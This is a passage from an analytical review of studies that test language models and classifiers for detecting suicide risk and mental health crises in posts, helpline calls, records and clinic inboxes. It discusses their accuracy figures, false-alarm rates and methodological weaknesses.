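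Invented text can be made harder to assess than this. NeuroFlow, whose app invites patients to keep a journal, used GPT-4o mini to write entries with varying degrees of suicidal thinking and directness. Five clinicians rated 125 of these entries as no, low, moderate or high risk for *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025). They agreed only moderately overall (kappa 0.54), and barely better than chance on the entries they felt least sure about (0.12).

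A combination of five GPT models reached 94% sensitivity and 91% specificity in identifying entries that needed intervention, meaning those rated moderate or high risk. Its agreement with the clinicians on this decision was 100% for the entries they rated most confidently and 83% for those they rated least confidently. It rated only 31 entries as no risk, compared with the clinicians' 55, a tendency towards caution that the vignette studies also found.

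### Posts by people in distress

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses 600 real posts from Reddit, a public discussion site where posts are often long and confused. They come from forums on subjects such as suicide, domestic violence and loneliness. Four mental health professionals labelled them with seven kinds of crisis: active suicidal thoughts, passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. They also marked each crisis as ongoing or past, because someone describing an assault from ten years ago may need a different response from someone in danger tonight.

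The team counted a model as right only if it gave exactly the correct set of labels, including the timing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each did this on 82% of posts, and a majority vote among those two and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 84.5%. These scores may be slightly too high. A psychologist rechecked 131 labels that differed from the GPT and Claude answers, but not those that matched, so corrections would tend to raise the models' scores.

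A triage service cares more about whether the model detects a crisis at all. The published figures imply that GPT-5 labelled 11 of the 414 crisis posts "no crisis" and raised false alarms on 23 of the 186 other posts, a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of 88%. These results are close to the Verily filter's on the NVIDIA messages.

Byun and colleagues found that models applied the child abuse label too widely. One post described a boy of 11 or 12 pressuring a seven-year-old to undress, which the experts classed as sexual harassment because both were children. Models also confused active with passive suicidal thoughts. An 18-year-old whose parents had thrown them out wrote, "I don't know if I'll do it". The experts classed this as passive because there was no method or plan, but GPT-5 classed it as active. On the UK triage scale, a clear plan can shorten the target response time from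 24 hours to 4.

GPT-5 also seems to have mistaken past events for current ones. It caught 92% of ongoing domestic violence, but it was right about only 61% of the posts it gave that label, and it missed about a quarter of the past cases. The pattern was similar for rape and sexual harassment. In triage, this error is safer than the reverse, though it would add to the queue.

Some of the labelling rules do not suit a triage service. The experts labelled only the poster's own experience, so "My friend was choked by her husband" counts as no crisis, although many referrals start with a worried relative or friend. They also left doubtful cases unlabelled, whereas triage clinicians following the Victorian guidelines should err on the side of caution. The categories leave out psychosis, mania and eating disorders. Gemini's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts, so a service using such a model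 would need a rule that sends any message the model does not answer straight to a person.

Clinicians disagree more when the categories include states with no clear threshold. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, sorted messages from 12 public datasets, some of them synthetic, into suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking and no crisis. Four experts, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health practice and lived experience, labelled 206 of the messages, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.55. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.65.

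Anxiety was the hardest category to label. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another expert labelled it as no crisis about half the time. Risk-taking was also hard to distinguish from no crisis, and disagreement was greater between the model and the experts (52%) than among the experts (36%). People who take risks to punish themselves may say only something like "I don't care what happens".

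GPT-4o mini labelled the paper's main test set of about 2,000 messages, so the set does not measure how well models detect crises. The team used it to judge chatbots' replies. This matters for later work that reuses the data. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same six crisis types, and GPT-4o mini beat much newer models, including GPT-5.1. If the study used the GPT-4o mini labels, it was comparing that model with its own earlier answers. In the same study, most models often labelled violent thoughts as no crisis, and models specialised for mental health did worse than general ones.

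### Intake answers

A patient's first message to a service may not contain the information that a tool needs. Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) tested this at Brightside, a US telehealth company, in *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction Among Telemental Health Patients*. They gave GPT-4 and six senior Brightside clinicians the reasons for seeking help that patients had typed at intake, and asked them to predict whether each patient had reported suicidal thoughts with a plan in a separate part of the intake form.

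GPT-4 identified 62% of the 140 patients who had reported a suicide plan at intake, and the clinicians identified 53% on average. When the clinicians flagged a patient, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4. Both did worse at identifying patients who would report a plan later in treatment. Brightside studied its own patients using its own staff, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but even a better model cannot recover what a patient did not write. Asking patients directly, as the form did, gets information that neither the clinicians nor GPT-4 could infer from the text.

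### Helpline calls

Embrace runs Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, where operators go through the Columbia suicide scale with callers. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used the operators' entries as reference labels for 383 calls. Software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, so the audio never left the building. The team also translated the transcripts into English to see whether models did better in English.

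The team counted a call as "at risk" if the caller had a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide, and as "high risk" if the caller had thought of a method, had some intent to act, or had a plan. This definition of high risk is broader than the common scoring of the Columbia scale, which does not count thinking of a method alone as high risk. The team tested large open models before and after fine-tuning on about 80% of the calls. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, on the held-back calls.

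| Text and model | At risk (75 calls) | High risk (60 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Arabic-focused model, instructions only | 13%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Arabic, same model, fine-tuned | 74%, 72% | 67%, 93% |
| English, general model, instructions only | 38%, 78% | 61%, 86% |
| English, same model, fine-tuned | 77%, 75% | 89%, 86% |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. With instructions alone, the Arabic-focused model flagged none of the 18 high-risk calls. The definition of risk also mattered, as the fine-tuned models were better at distinguishing high-risk calls from the rest than at distinguishing at-risk calls. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because people talk about methods and plans directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. Smaller models often did far worse. The smallest fine-tuned model found 28% of the high-risk calls in Arabic, and two older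 Arabic language models labelled nearly every call as at risk.

The comparison between languages is much less certain. The English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and the Arabic model found 12, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The sample is also selective. The team had already excluded calls shorter than five minutes or longer than ten, and could match only 545 of its 987 transcripts to an operator's record.

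The operators asked about suicide during the calls, so the transcripts probably contain many of the questions and answers on which the labels were based. A model can then do well partly by finding an answer the caller has already given. That would still be useful for the jobs Ma and colleagues propose, such as flagging calls for a supervisor or choosing whom to ring back, but it does not help an operator decide which waiting caller to answer first.

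Transcripts also lose the caller's tone of voice. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, averaging 39 minutes. Two senior assessors had rated the calls as no crisis, low crisis or medium-to-high crisis. A speech model detected signs such as sobbing or a trembling voice and added notes on them to the transcripts. A small LLM, fine-tuned on the annotated transcripts, then classified the crisis level.

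This system was right on 80.5% of calls with the notes on the voice and 76.4% without them. A larger LLM without fine-tuning was right on 45.5%, not much better than the 37% expected from always choosing the most common level. Scores varied by several points between rounds of testing, so the benefit of the voice notes is uncertain. The team does not report how many medium-to-high crisis calls the system missed, the figure a hotline would most need to know.

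Long calls cause problems that single messages do not. Chiba and colleagues had too few calls to train on whole ones, so they cut each into five-minute pieces, had the model rate every piece and took the majority rating. Accuracy was 71.1% without this step. But a majority vote could miss a caller who mentions pills only once, near the end, because the calmer pieces could outnumber that one. A service could instead act on the most worrying piece, but this would cause more false alarms.

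Neither team tested models close to the strongest now available, so the weak results from instructions alone may not hold for current models. Both systems read finished calls, and neither study measured how early in a conversation a model could recognise the danger.

### Text written outside any service

People in crisis may write to friends or type into a search engine instead of contacting a service. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers in research studies typed on their phones. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of the teenagers, and 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide.

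The team compared a word list they had built for teenage slang with GPT-4o mini, which they prompted with a few examples. Both caught 86% of the suicide-related entries, but 57% of the word list's flags were correct, compared with 36% of GPT-4o mini's. The comparison favours the word list because the team had refined it on similar entries but had not fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Even so, a simple keyword filter fitted to its users can outperform a general model used without fine-tuning.

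Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in a larger group and found that 53% were about suicide. Of those, only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and serious intent or behaviour, while about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kms" means "kill myself"). So roughly one flagged entry in 13 came from a teenager who was seriously suicidal at the time. GPT-4o mini did poorly at identifying these entries, catching 65% of them with a PPV of 34%.

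Distinguishing jokes about suicide from serious statements has clinical value. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide no more often than other teenagers, but they wrote serious statements about their own current suicidal thoughts more than three times as often. Using GPT-4o mini to check the word list's flags also separated teenagers with this history from the others better than the word list alone. But the software recorded only what each teenager typed, not the replies, and staff sometimes could not tell what "kms" meant on its own.

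### Why false alarm rates differ so much

Sensitivity was fairly high in most of these tests, while specificity varied with the kind of non-crisis text. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini below are calculated from the published results.

| Test | Non-crisis text | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Routine health questions | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini (Bloom and colleagues) | Everyday typing | 86% | 99% |
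| GPT-5 (Byun and colleagues) | Posts, many from distressed people | 97% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned English model (Ma and colleagues) | Calls to a suicide line | 89% | 86% |

The two highest specificities come from tests where most of the non-crisis text had nothing to do with mental health. One of those tests used invented messages and the other used real ones, so a test with real messages is not necessarily harder. Where the people not in crisis were often distressed, 12% to 14% of them were wrongly flagged as in crisis.

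If a clinic receives 1,000 messages and 20 are crises, a specificity of 99.2% means about 8 false alarms, and a specificity of 86% means about 137. A general health inbox full of questions about prescriptions will probably be closer to the first figure, and a community mental health team's inbox closer to the second. The telehealth company Cerebral has run an older kind of classifier on its incoming messages.

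## Tests on patient records and referrals

A clinician triaging a referral may have years of notes, old assessments and records of earlier referrals as well as the letter. Researchers can test a tool on this material retrospectively, without affecting anyone's care, by running it on old records and comparing its answers with a reference label. The label is usually either what clinicians decided at the time or what happened to the patient afterwards.

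### Past decisions and later events

Past triage decisions are plentiful, because every triaged patient has one. But a tool tested against them scores well by copying them, including the mistakes. If a team has tended to turn away people who drink heavily, a model that would have accepted them will be marked wrong. Such a test can never show that a tool is better than the clinicians, because every disagreement counts against the tool.

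Most tests of LLMs on emergency records treat a nurse's or physician's rating as the correct answer, although clinicians make triage errors. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) cites measured rates of mistriage by nurses across US emergency departments. The tests also give the model the whole record at once, whereas a nurse hears the main complaint first and learns the rest gradually. In the 2026 study, models that received the information in stages relied too heavily on the main complaint.

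Later events, such as a death or a transfer to intensive care, don't depend on the triage clinician's opinion, but they are an imperfect test of a tool's accuracy. If a clinician recognises a crisis and the patient gets help and recovers, the record shows no bad outcome, and a tool that flagged the patient will seem to have raised a false alarm. Serious events are also rare, and some happen months later for reasons that nobody could have found in the notes.

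Events work best as labels when they follow soon after triage and the patient already shows signs of them. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI tools that predicted critical care or deterioration among adults in emergency departments, and found an AUC of 0.874. They warn that this result does not show that the tools improve patient outcomes or are ready for use. In the studies below, no tool that predicts suicide from clinical notes came close to that AUC.

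### The Oxford referral model

Taylor and colleagues built a classifier to match patients to specialist teams and trained it on past decisions. They had access to about 8 million de-identified notes on 200,000 Oxford Health patients. They needed to know which team had accepted each patient, but the field where staff recorded this was unreliable. The researchers and the trust's clinicians worked out a substitute rule, which assumed that a team had accepted the patient if the referral was still open 14 days after it arrived. The researchers kept only accepted referrals, 17,629 for training and 4,272 for testing, and no patient appeared in both sets.

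The model had to choose between teams for eating disorders, intellectual disability, older adults, early psychosis, and mental health around pregnancy and birth, which is a much narrower task than triage. Taylor and colleagues left out crisis teams because those teams use very different criteria. They also left out general community mental health teams, which treat most patients, because these teams both sort referrals for others and take patients themselves, and including them had muddled the results. The model therefore cannot identify patients who need to be seen urgently or those who belong with a general team.

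Long records were the main technical problem. The team adapted RoBERTa, a small language model that reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the median set of notes ran to 1,323. They compared three solutions:

- **Voting.** The model reads each note separately, ignoring anything past 512 tokens, and names a team. The team with the most votes wins.
- **Cutting.** The notes form one long text, newest first, and the model reads as much as it can from the beginning. Taylor and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa and with Clinical Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens.
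- **Splitting.** The notes again form one text, but the software divides it into short segments, runs them all through the model and combines the results before choosing a team. On the team's hardware this worked for up to about 12,000 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, note by note | 93.5% | 0.85 |
| Cutting at 512 tokens | 97.4% | 0.92 |
| Cutting at 4,096 tokens | 97.5% | 0.92 |
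| Splitting into segments | 98.1% | 0.94 |

F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, and here it seems to give each of the five teams equal weight. It is lower than accuracy because the teams for older adults supplied far more referrals than the others, so a model that handles those well can have high accuracy even if it does worse on the small teams. Voting probably did worst because a two-line note about a phone call counts as much as a full assessment.

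There are reasons to discount the 98% accuracy. A model can identify many referrals to older adults' services from age alone, and many to the perinatal team from a recent birth. The 14-day rule is also only an estimate of what the teams decided, and Taylor and colleagues did not have clinicians triage a sample of the same records for comparison.

A more serious concern is that the model may have read notes written after the referral. Taylor and colleagues define each example as the referral plus any notes from the episode of care that followed, up to discharge. If the test included those later notes, the model could have read what the accepting team wrote about the patient, which no triage clinician has when the letter arrives. That would also help explain why the newest 512 tokens were almost enough on their own. A fair test would use only text that existed on the day of the referral.

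Nobody appears to have published a trial of the model in a working service since. The model belongs to an Oxford project called Chronosig, which has funding from England's National Institute for Health and Care Research and partnerships with four NHS trusts. Oxford Academic Health Partners' *Augmenting clinical decision making with Chronosig* describes commercial backing and an economic analysis as necessary steps towards a working platform, and Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Ongoing CRIS projects* lists the triage work as research. *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* reports on focus groups that included patients, about using such tools to triage people with depression that is difficult to treat.

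Other specialties have not progressed much further. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, searched for studies up to February 2024 that compared language software with human triage of outpatient referrals. They found ten, none in psychiatry, and nearly all used methods older than today's LLMs. Only one tool had been deployed in a hospital, in Chile, where staff could use it to correct their own classification errors.

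The ten studies suggest that choosing where to send a patient is easier than judging how soon they should be seen. A tool that chose a specialty from appointment requests had an AUC of 0.95. One that separated urgent from non-urgent letters to a spine surgery service had an AUC of 0.62 and identified only 49% of the urgent ones. The comparison is rough, because the spine study had 413 letters and Lim Fung and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high. But the difference is a reason not to treat the Oxford result as evidence that a model can judge urgency.

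### Seven models on 39,375 emergency visits

The largest of these tests used LLMs available to the public through a browser. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) covered every visit to the emergency department of a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, over almost 14 months. Seven models each received the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if staff had recorded them. Each model had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, choose one of 15 destinations, and indicate whether the patient needed admission. The reference labels were the decisions of the 25 physicians who had triaged the patients in person.

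Agreement on urgency was moderate at best. Nedos and colleagues used a weighted kappa in which an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465 and the instant version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176. The abstract gives the best raw accuracy as 61.7%, while the detailed results put DeepSeek's at 59.4%. The abstract also lists the same kappa for Claude Sonnet 4 as for DeepSeek, but the detailed results list 0.402 for Claude, which also did worse than DeepSeek in a direct comparison on the same patients.

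DeepSeek's score also excludes 3,794 patients (9.6% of the total) for whom the model returned an invalid answer, such as a clinic that does not exist. If those count as failures, it chose the physician's level for about 54% of patients. A hospital would need to notice which patients had no valid answer and have staff triage them in the usual way.

All seven models rated patients as more urgent on average than the physicians did, as most chatbots did on the psychiatric vignettes, but they differed on admission. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified about 75% of the patients whom physicians admitted and about 76% of those they did not. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients. A department that chose a model for its caution on the triage scale could therefore end up with one that misses most of the patients physicians would admit.

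Here too the models were better at choosing a destination than at judging severity. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the physician's choice for 67% of patients. Its F1 was 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, but 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes some of the least sick. Its worst result, 0.02, was for orthopaedics. The hospital has no orthopaedics department and handles only a few urgent cases. The physicians had this information but the model didn't. Mental health services differ at least as much as hospitals in what they offer, so a tool for them would need a list of local teams and what each one accepts.

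Psychiatry was one of the 15 destinations, but the written results give no figure for psychiatric patients. The weak results on severity are still a bad sign, because judged severity determines a suicidal patient's level on this scale.

It is hard to say how far these models fall short of a physician, because no second physician rated the same patients and the kappa between any two of the 25 physicians is unknown. The models were also given an English version of brief notes, and the single prompt named the triage scale without defining its levels. In the rheumatology test by Roberts, a fuller prompt helped the weaker models considerably. Most of the seven models have since had stronger successors, so the exact scores are probably out of date. Still, GPT-5 missed none of the 28 invented psychiatric emergencies but agreed poorly with physicians on real records, which is a reason to be cautious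 about relying on vignettes.

### Stigmatising details

Testing a model against clinicians' past decisions cannot expose a bias that the model and the clinicians share. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas instead used patients' later deterioration as the label (Jarrett et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026). UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design.

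The team used emergency records from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Stanford Medicine in California. Each pair of patients had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of the two later got worse. Three open-source LLMs had to choose which patient in each pair should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and checked whether the choice changed.

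The researchers tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, and the results varied a lot between models. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

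Stigmatising wording also did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the pairs differ in more than tone. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second describes a patient in a different and more dangerous state, so a model should respond to it, though not by lowering the priority. Similarly, "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" leaves out the 17 visits in the past year that its counterpart mentions. The measured differences therefore probably reflect both stigma and different facts.

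The figures of 9.4% and 9.5% come from the worst cases, and the models compared only two patients at a time, not a full waiting room. The finding still matters for mental health because many people who come to an emergency department in a crisis have come before, and their records contain a psychiatric history. Some of them will also have a physical illness that needs urgent treatment. Clinicians who see the tool's ranking may correct it or follow it, depending on how much weight they give its advice.

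The practical lesson for a mental health service is to test a tool twice on the same old records, once with such details and once without. Deleting psychiatric history from the record would be a poor fix, because a previous suicide attempt is one of the most useful things a triage clinician can know.

### Recognising risk and predicting death

A language model can look for signs that someone is in danger now, such as a suicide plan, a recent overdose or a refusal to eat. It can also try to estimate whether a person will die by suicide at some later date. People call both tasks "suicide risk assessment", but models do much better at the first, which is what triage mostly needs. Someone with several long-standing risk factors may be safe to wait two weeks, while someone with none may have made a suicide plan that day.

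The easiest task is finding what a clinician has already written down. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) ran Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model on notes from Oxford Health, inside the trust's secure research system. They used labelled examples to refine the model's instructions but did not train it further. The model found 92% of the notes that recorded self-harm, and 92% of the notes it flagged did record self-harm.

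The model had more difficulty identifying when self-harm had occurred. It mislabelled about 13 of the 51 test notes describing self-harm in the past 90 days. These errors matter because the risk of suicide and repeated self-harm is highest soon after an episode. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, the same kind of model as in the referral study, was slightly better when the task was only to separate recent self-harm from everything else.

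The test notes also came from a set that a smaller Gemma model had flagged as mentioning self-harm. Any note that the smaller model missed could not appear in the test, so the 92% may be somewhat too high.

Predicting a death is much harder. In *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, McCoy and Perlis (2025) started with 458,053 adults who stayed in one of two Massachusetts teaching hospitals between 2005 and 2014 for medical or surgical care rather than in locked psychiatric units. They identified 1,995 who later died by suicide or accident. They included accidents because death certificates record some suicides that way. They matched each of the 1,995 with five other patients by age, sex, race, insurance, hospital, year and burden of physical illness.

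Each model read one discharge note per patient, with a list of risk and protective factors, and estimated the risk of suicide over the next 12 months as a number between 0 and 1. McCoy and Perlis used the c-statistic, a version of AUC for studies that follow people over time, to measure how well the scores ranked patients.

| Model | C-statistic |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from an earlier study of the same patients | 0.67 |
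| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary version | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 |

The scores carried some information about risk. In the quarter of patients whom the reasoning model scored highest, 10% had died by suicide or accident within 401 days, compared with 1,710 days in the lowest quarter. But McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither this model nor GPT-4o ranks patients well enough for clinical use. Matching made the task harder, because if every older man who died is compared with five other older men, the higher risk among older men doesn't help a model tell them apart. The notes also made it harder, since a note about a gallbladder operation may contain very little information that any model could use to predict a death three years later.

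The small models offer more privacy because they run on an ordinary Apple computer, so the notes need never leave the hospital. The reasoning model writes out its steps before it gives a score, but it was no more accurate than the ordinary version. Any benefit of the written steps would have to be something other than better accuracy.

McCoy and Perlis used software to sort the model's reasons into 25 topics and checked which topics were associated with actual deaths. Among the sixth of patients with the highest scores, death was more likely when the reasons focused on substance use and less likely when they focused on surgery or illnesses of old age. The odds ratios support only substance use as a sign of a correct prediction, though the abstract lists all three. Among the sixth with the lowest scores, deaths were more common when the reasons mentioned falls and injuries. The model seems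 to have treated a fall as a physical problem, while the outcome included accidental deaths.

This can help a developer find kinds of patient that a model handles badly, but it is much less useful to a nurse assessing one patient. The topics only became informative once the researchers knew who had died, and the software could not distinguish "has access to lethal means" from "has no access to lethal means". A fluent explanation also doesn't show that a score is right, since the chatbots in the vignette test described patients' deterioration accurately and then rated them too low.

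In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) used notes on US veterans who had received care in 2017–2018, and compared 4,584 who died by suicide with 22,657 who did not. The Department of Veterans Affairs already scores its patients with an algorithm called REACH-VET, which uses coded data such as diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers matched the two groups on their REACH-VET scores, so the test measures what the notes add to the score.

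Their three language models were older and smaller than today's chatbots and could not follow instructions. They turned each note into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier learned from those numbers which patients had died. The team varied how far back the notes went but always left out the final six days, when staff might already have been writing about the crisis. Each cell below gives the best language model's AUC from notes alone, then with 61 facts about the patient added.

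| REACH-VET risk group | Up to 30 days back | Up to 90 days | Up to 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.69 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| Moderate | 0.59, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| High | 0.61, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.52, 0.68 |

With notes alone, the AUC never exceeded 0.644. In the high-risk group, it fell almost to chance when the notes went back nine months, probably because routine entries obscured the recent ones. Coded facts about the patient helped more than the choice of language model. The highest AUC in the study, 0.751, came from combining those facts with a simple count of words and phrases, but this was only slightly above the best language model.

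Words such as "suicide", "attempt" and "plan" were among the most influential in the models, as were terms for risk flags and assessments, so a high score partly means that a clinician was already worried. The test also had an advantage over a live service, because the researchers counted the notes back from the date of death, which a clinic would not know.

The high-risk group, the top 1% of REACH-VET scores, accounted for only about one in ten of the suicides. Risk is strongly concentrated in this group, but a service that monitored only these patients would miss those who accounted for the rest. Levy and colleagues think language models could help most with lower-risk patients, who use mental health services less and are less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. Newer models might do better with these notes, and the team expects further training on the department's own records to help.

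Most of a better model's flags would still be wrong, because deaths by suicide or accident are rare. In the Massachusetts hospitals, 1,995 of 458,053 patients died this way, or about 1 in 230 over several years. Among 10,000 discharged patients, a tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity, well above anything in these two studies, would flag about 35 of the 44 who went on to die by suicide or accident, along with about 1,990 who did not. Roughly one flag in 58 would be right, and it would not show the clinician when the patient was most at risk.

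## Flagging tools in live services

The best-documented flagging tool in a live mental health service is an older classifier rather than an LLM. The US telehealth company Cerebral built it for a chat inbox where patients mostly ask about appointments and medication, but occasionally write that they want to die. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool works and how it performed on every patient message sent in October 2022. The research team included Cerebral staff.

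### Cerebral's Crisis Message Detector

The tool is meant to catch suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-harm. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" count as crises too.

Every ten minutes, a script collects new messages and keeps only those containing at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" or "hopelessness". Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then weights each word and short phrase in the remaining messages to estimate the probability that each message indicates a crisis. The software posts every message above a cut-off probability to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, with a link to the patient's record. Crisis specialists read each post and press a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Staff still read the messages that the tool does not flag and make all the decisions, so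 the tool only changes the order in which they read messages.

To set the cut-off, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that means flagging any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being a crisis. The team used a lower cut-off of 1%.

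Only 17 of 596 random messages that had passed the filter were crises. To find more training examples, the researchers used the crisis team's log of past cases and labelled what those patients had written in the week before each case. Of these 606 messages, 365 were crises. The researchers trained the model on 721 messages from the two sets combined and tested it on the other 481. Before launch, they retrained it on all 1,202.

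| | Retrospective test | Live month |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | about 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| PPV | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |

On the retrospective test the tool was close to useless as a filter. Judging by the figures, it flagged about 440 of the 481 messages, and flagging all of them would have given a PPV of 0.33. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement in the live month to a difference in the non-crisis messages. Many in the retrospective test came from people who were days away from a crisis, such as one who wrote "I sense a danger". Most live messages were more like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

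That explanation is plausible, but the team's check supports it less than it seems to. They removed non-crisis messages from the live data until crises were as common as in the first test, and the AUC fell to 0.82. AUC does not depend on how common crises are, so removing those messages at random should have left it about the same. It probably fell because they removed only messages the tool had correctly left unflagged, which would leave the harder non-crisis messages in the data.

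The live specificity of 0.97 covers only the 9,795 messages that passed the keyword filter, which had already discarded about 90% of the inbox. Across all messages, specificity was about 99.7%. Applying the 97% to the whole inbox would give around 3,000 false alarms a month, but there were fewer than 300. The tool raised roughly 780 flags in the month, or 25 a day, and about 17 a day were correct. The published median score for non-crisis messages, 0.019, is inconsistent with these figures because it is above the cut-off, which would mean that the tool flagged more than half of those messages.

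### From nine hours to ten minutes

During the live month, the daily median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist marking the flag ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Before the tool was introduced, the average response time for chat messages was over nine hours, according to an internal analysis.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and its two figures measure different things. The earlier one is an average for chat messages in general, which a few messages left over a weekend can raise a lot. The later one is a median for flagged messages only, so it excludes crises that the tool missed. The timing also stops when a specialist presses a button, which may be well before anyone speaks to the patient. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) therefore overstates what was measured when it describes the change as a cut in the time taken "to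 reach a patient".

Still, the gap is so large that some of it is probably real. Specialists typically marked a flag within a minute after it appeared, and nearly all of the remaining delay came from the software. That speed depends on crisis specialists watching the channel. A community team that checks its flags twice a day would gain much less.

The gain also depends on how long people waited before the tool was introduced. Swaminathan and colleagues cite Crisis Text Line, a US text service that used machine learning to move high-risk texters up its queue. The median wait fell from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th percentile fell from 35 minutes to 11.

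The Cerebral study did not measure whether patients did better. The team suggests hospital admissions and emergency visits as subjects for future work.

There is less published evidence on other live flagging tools. NeuroFlow, the company behind the journal app, has used a list of phrases associated with suicidal thoughts. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* reports that 58% of the people it flagged might otherwise have gone unnoticed, including 19% who had never completed the depression questionnaire. Some of the others had presumably completed it and denied suicidal thoughts. A few may have been telling the truth, so an unknown number of the 58% may be false alarms. In general medicine, TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that a language-processing tool run by the Southern California Permanente Medical Group picked out high-priority patient messages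 with 81% accuracy, and that clinicians replied nearly 17 hours faster.

### False alarms and staff time

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are urgent, and its tool has 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The tool flags 98 of the 100 urgent messages and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 98 of the 593 flags are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 16.5%. If 10% of the messages were urgent, the same tool would raise 980 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, and its PPV would be 68.5%.

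The table converts these flags into hours, assuming that a clinician spends three minutes on each. This is a reasonable guess, as TechTarget, a trade publication, mentions a 2023 analysis that tied each patient message to 2.3 extra minutes in the records system. The last row uses the specificity that Cerebral's tool achieved across its whole inbox.

| Urgent share | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV | Reading time |
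|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98 | 495 | 16.5% | 30 hours |
| 10% | 95% | 980 | 450 | 68.5% | 72 hours |
| 1% | 99.7% | 98 | 30 | 77% | 6 hours |

In the first row, false alarms take up 25 of the 30 hours. The total depends heavily on the time spent per flag. It would be 10 hours at the pace of Cerebral's specialists, who took about a minute per flag. If the clinician opens the record and tries to phone the patient, each flag could easily take ten minutes, for a total of 99 hours.

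Raising specificity by less than five points cuts false alarms from 495 to 30. Specificity varied widely in the tests on labelled messages and calls, so a service has to measure it on its own incoming messages.

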